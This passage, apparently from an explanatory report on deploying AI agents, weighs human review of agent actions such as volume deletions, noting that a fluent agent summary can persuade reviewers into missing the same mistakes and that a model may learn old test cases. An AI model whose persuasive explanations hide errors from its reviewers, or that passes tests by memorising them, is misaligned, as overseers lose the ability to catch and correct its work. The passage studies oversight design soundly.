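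A second reviewer could change the answer. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of mistakes, both miss 9%, and the expected time falls to 20 + 0.01 × 0.09 × 12,000 ≈ 31 minutes. But if the second reviewer misses the same mistakes as the first, the expected time rises to 56 minutes. Reviewers who both read the agent's summary are likely to miss the same mistakes, because a fluent explanation can persuade both, as it did the graders in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. A reviewer should therefore look at the volume and its settings before reading the agent's reasons.

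Asking the agent to review itself is cheaper but less dependable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers, so a tester should count the answers it spoils as well as the errors it fixes. Human reviewers can also reject good work, as METR's maintainers did with patches that their projects had already accepted. A company can measure how often its reviewers reject good requests and approve bad ones by mixing known examples of both into a trial queue.

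Reducing the loss from a mistake may be the simplest option. Suppose the hosting company keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and someone would notice a mistaken deletion within that time and restore the data in 30 minutes. A 1% failure rate then adds an average of 0.3 minutes of work per deletion, so a ten-minute review is no longer worthwhile. This works only if someone would notice in time, which the company should also test.

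Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live work, with higher minimums for agents that act alone. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. They also recommend repeating the tests over time. A new model, prompt or tool can change the results, so the company should rerun its test cases after such a change and add new ones in case the model has learned the old ones.
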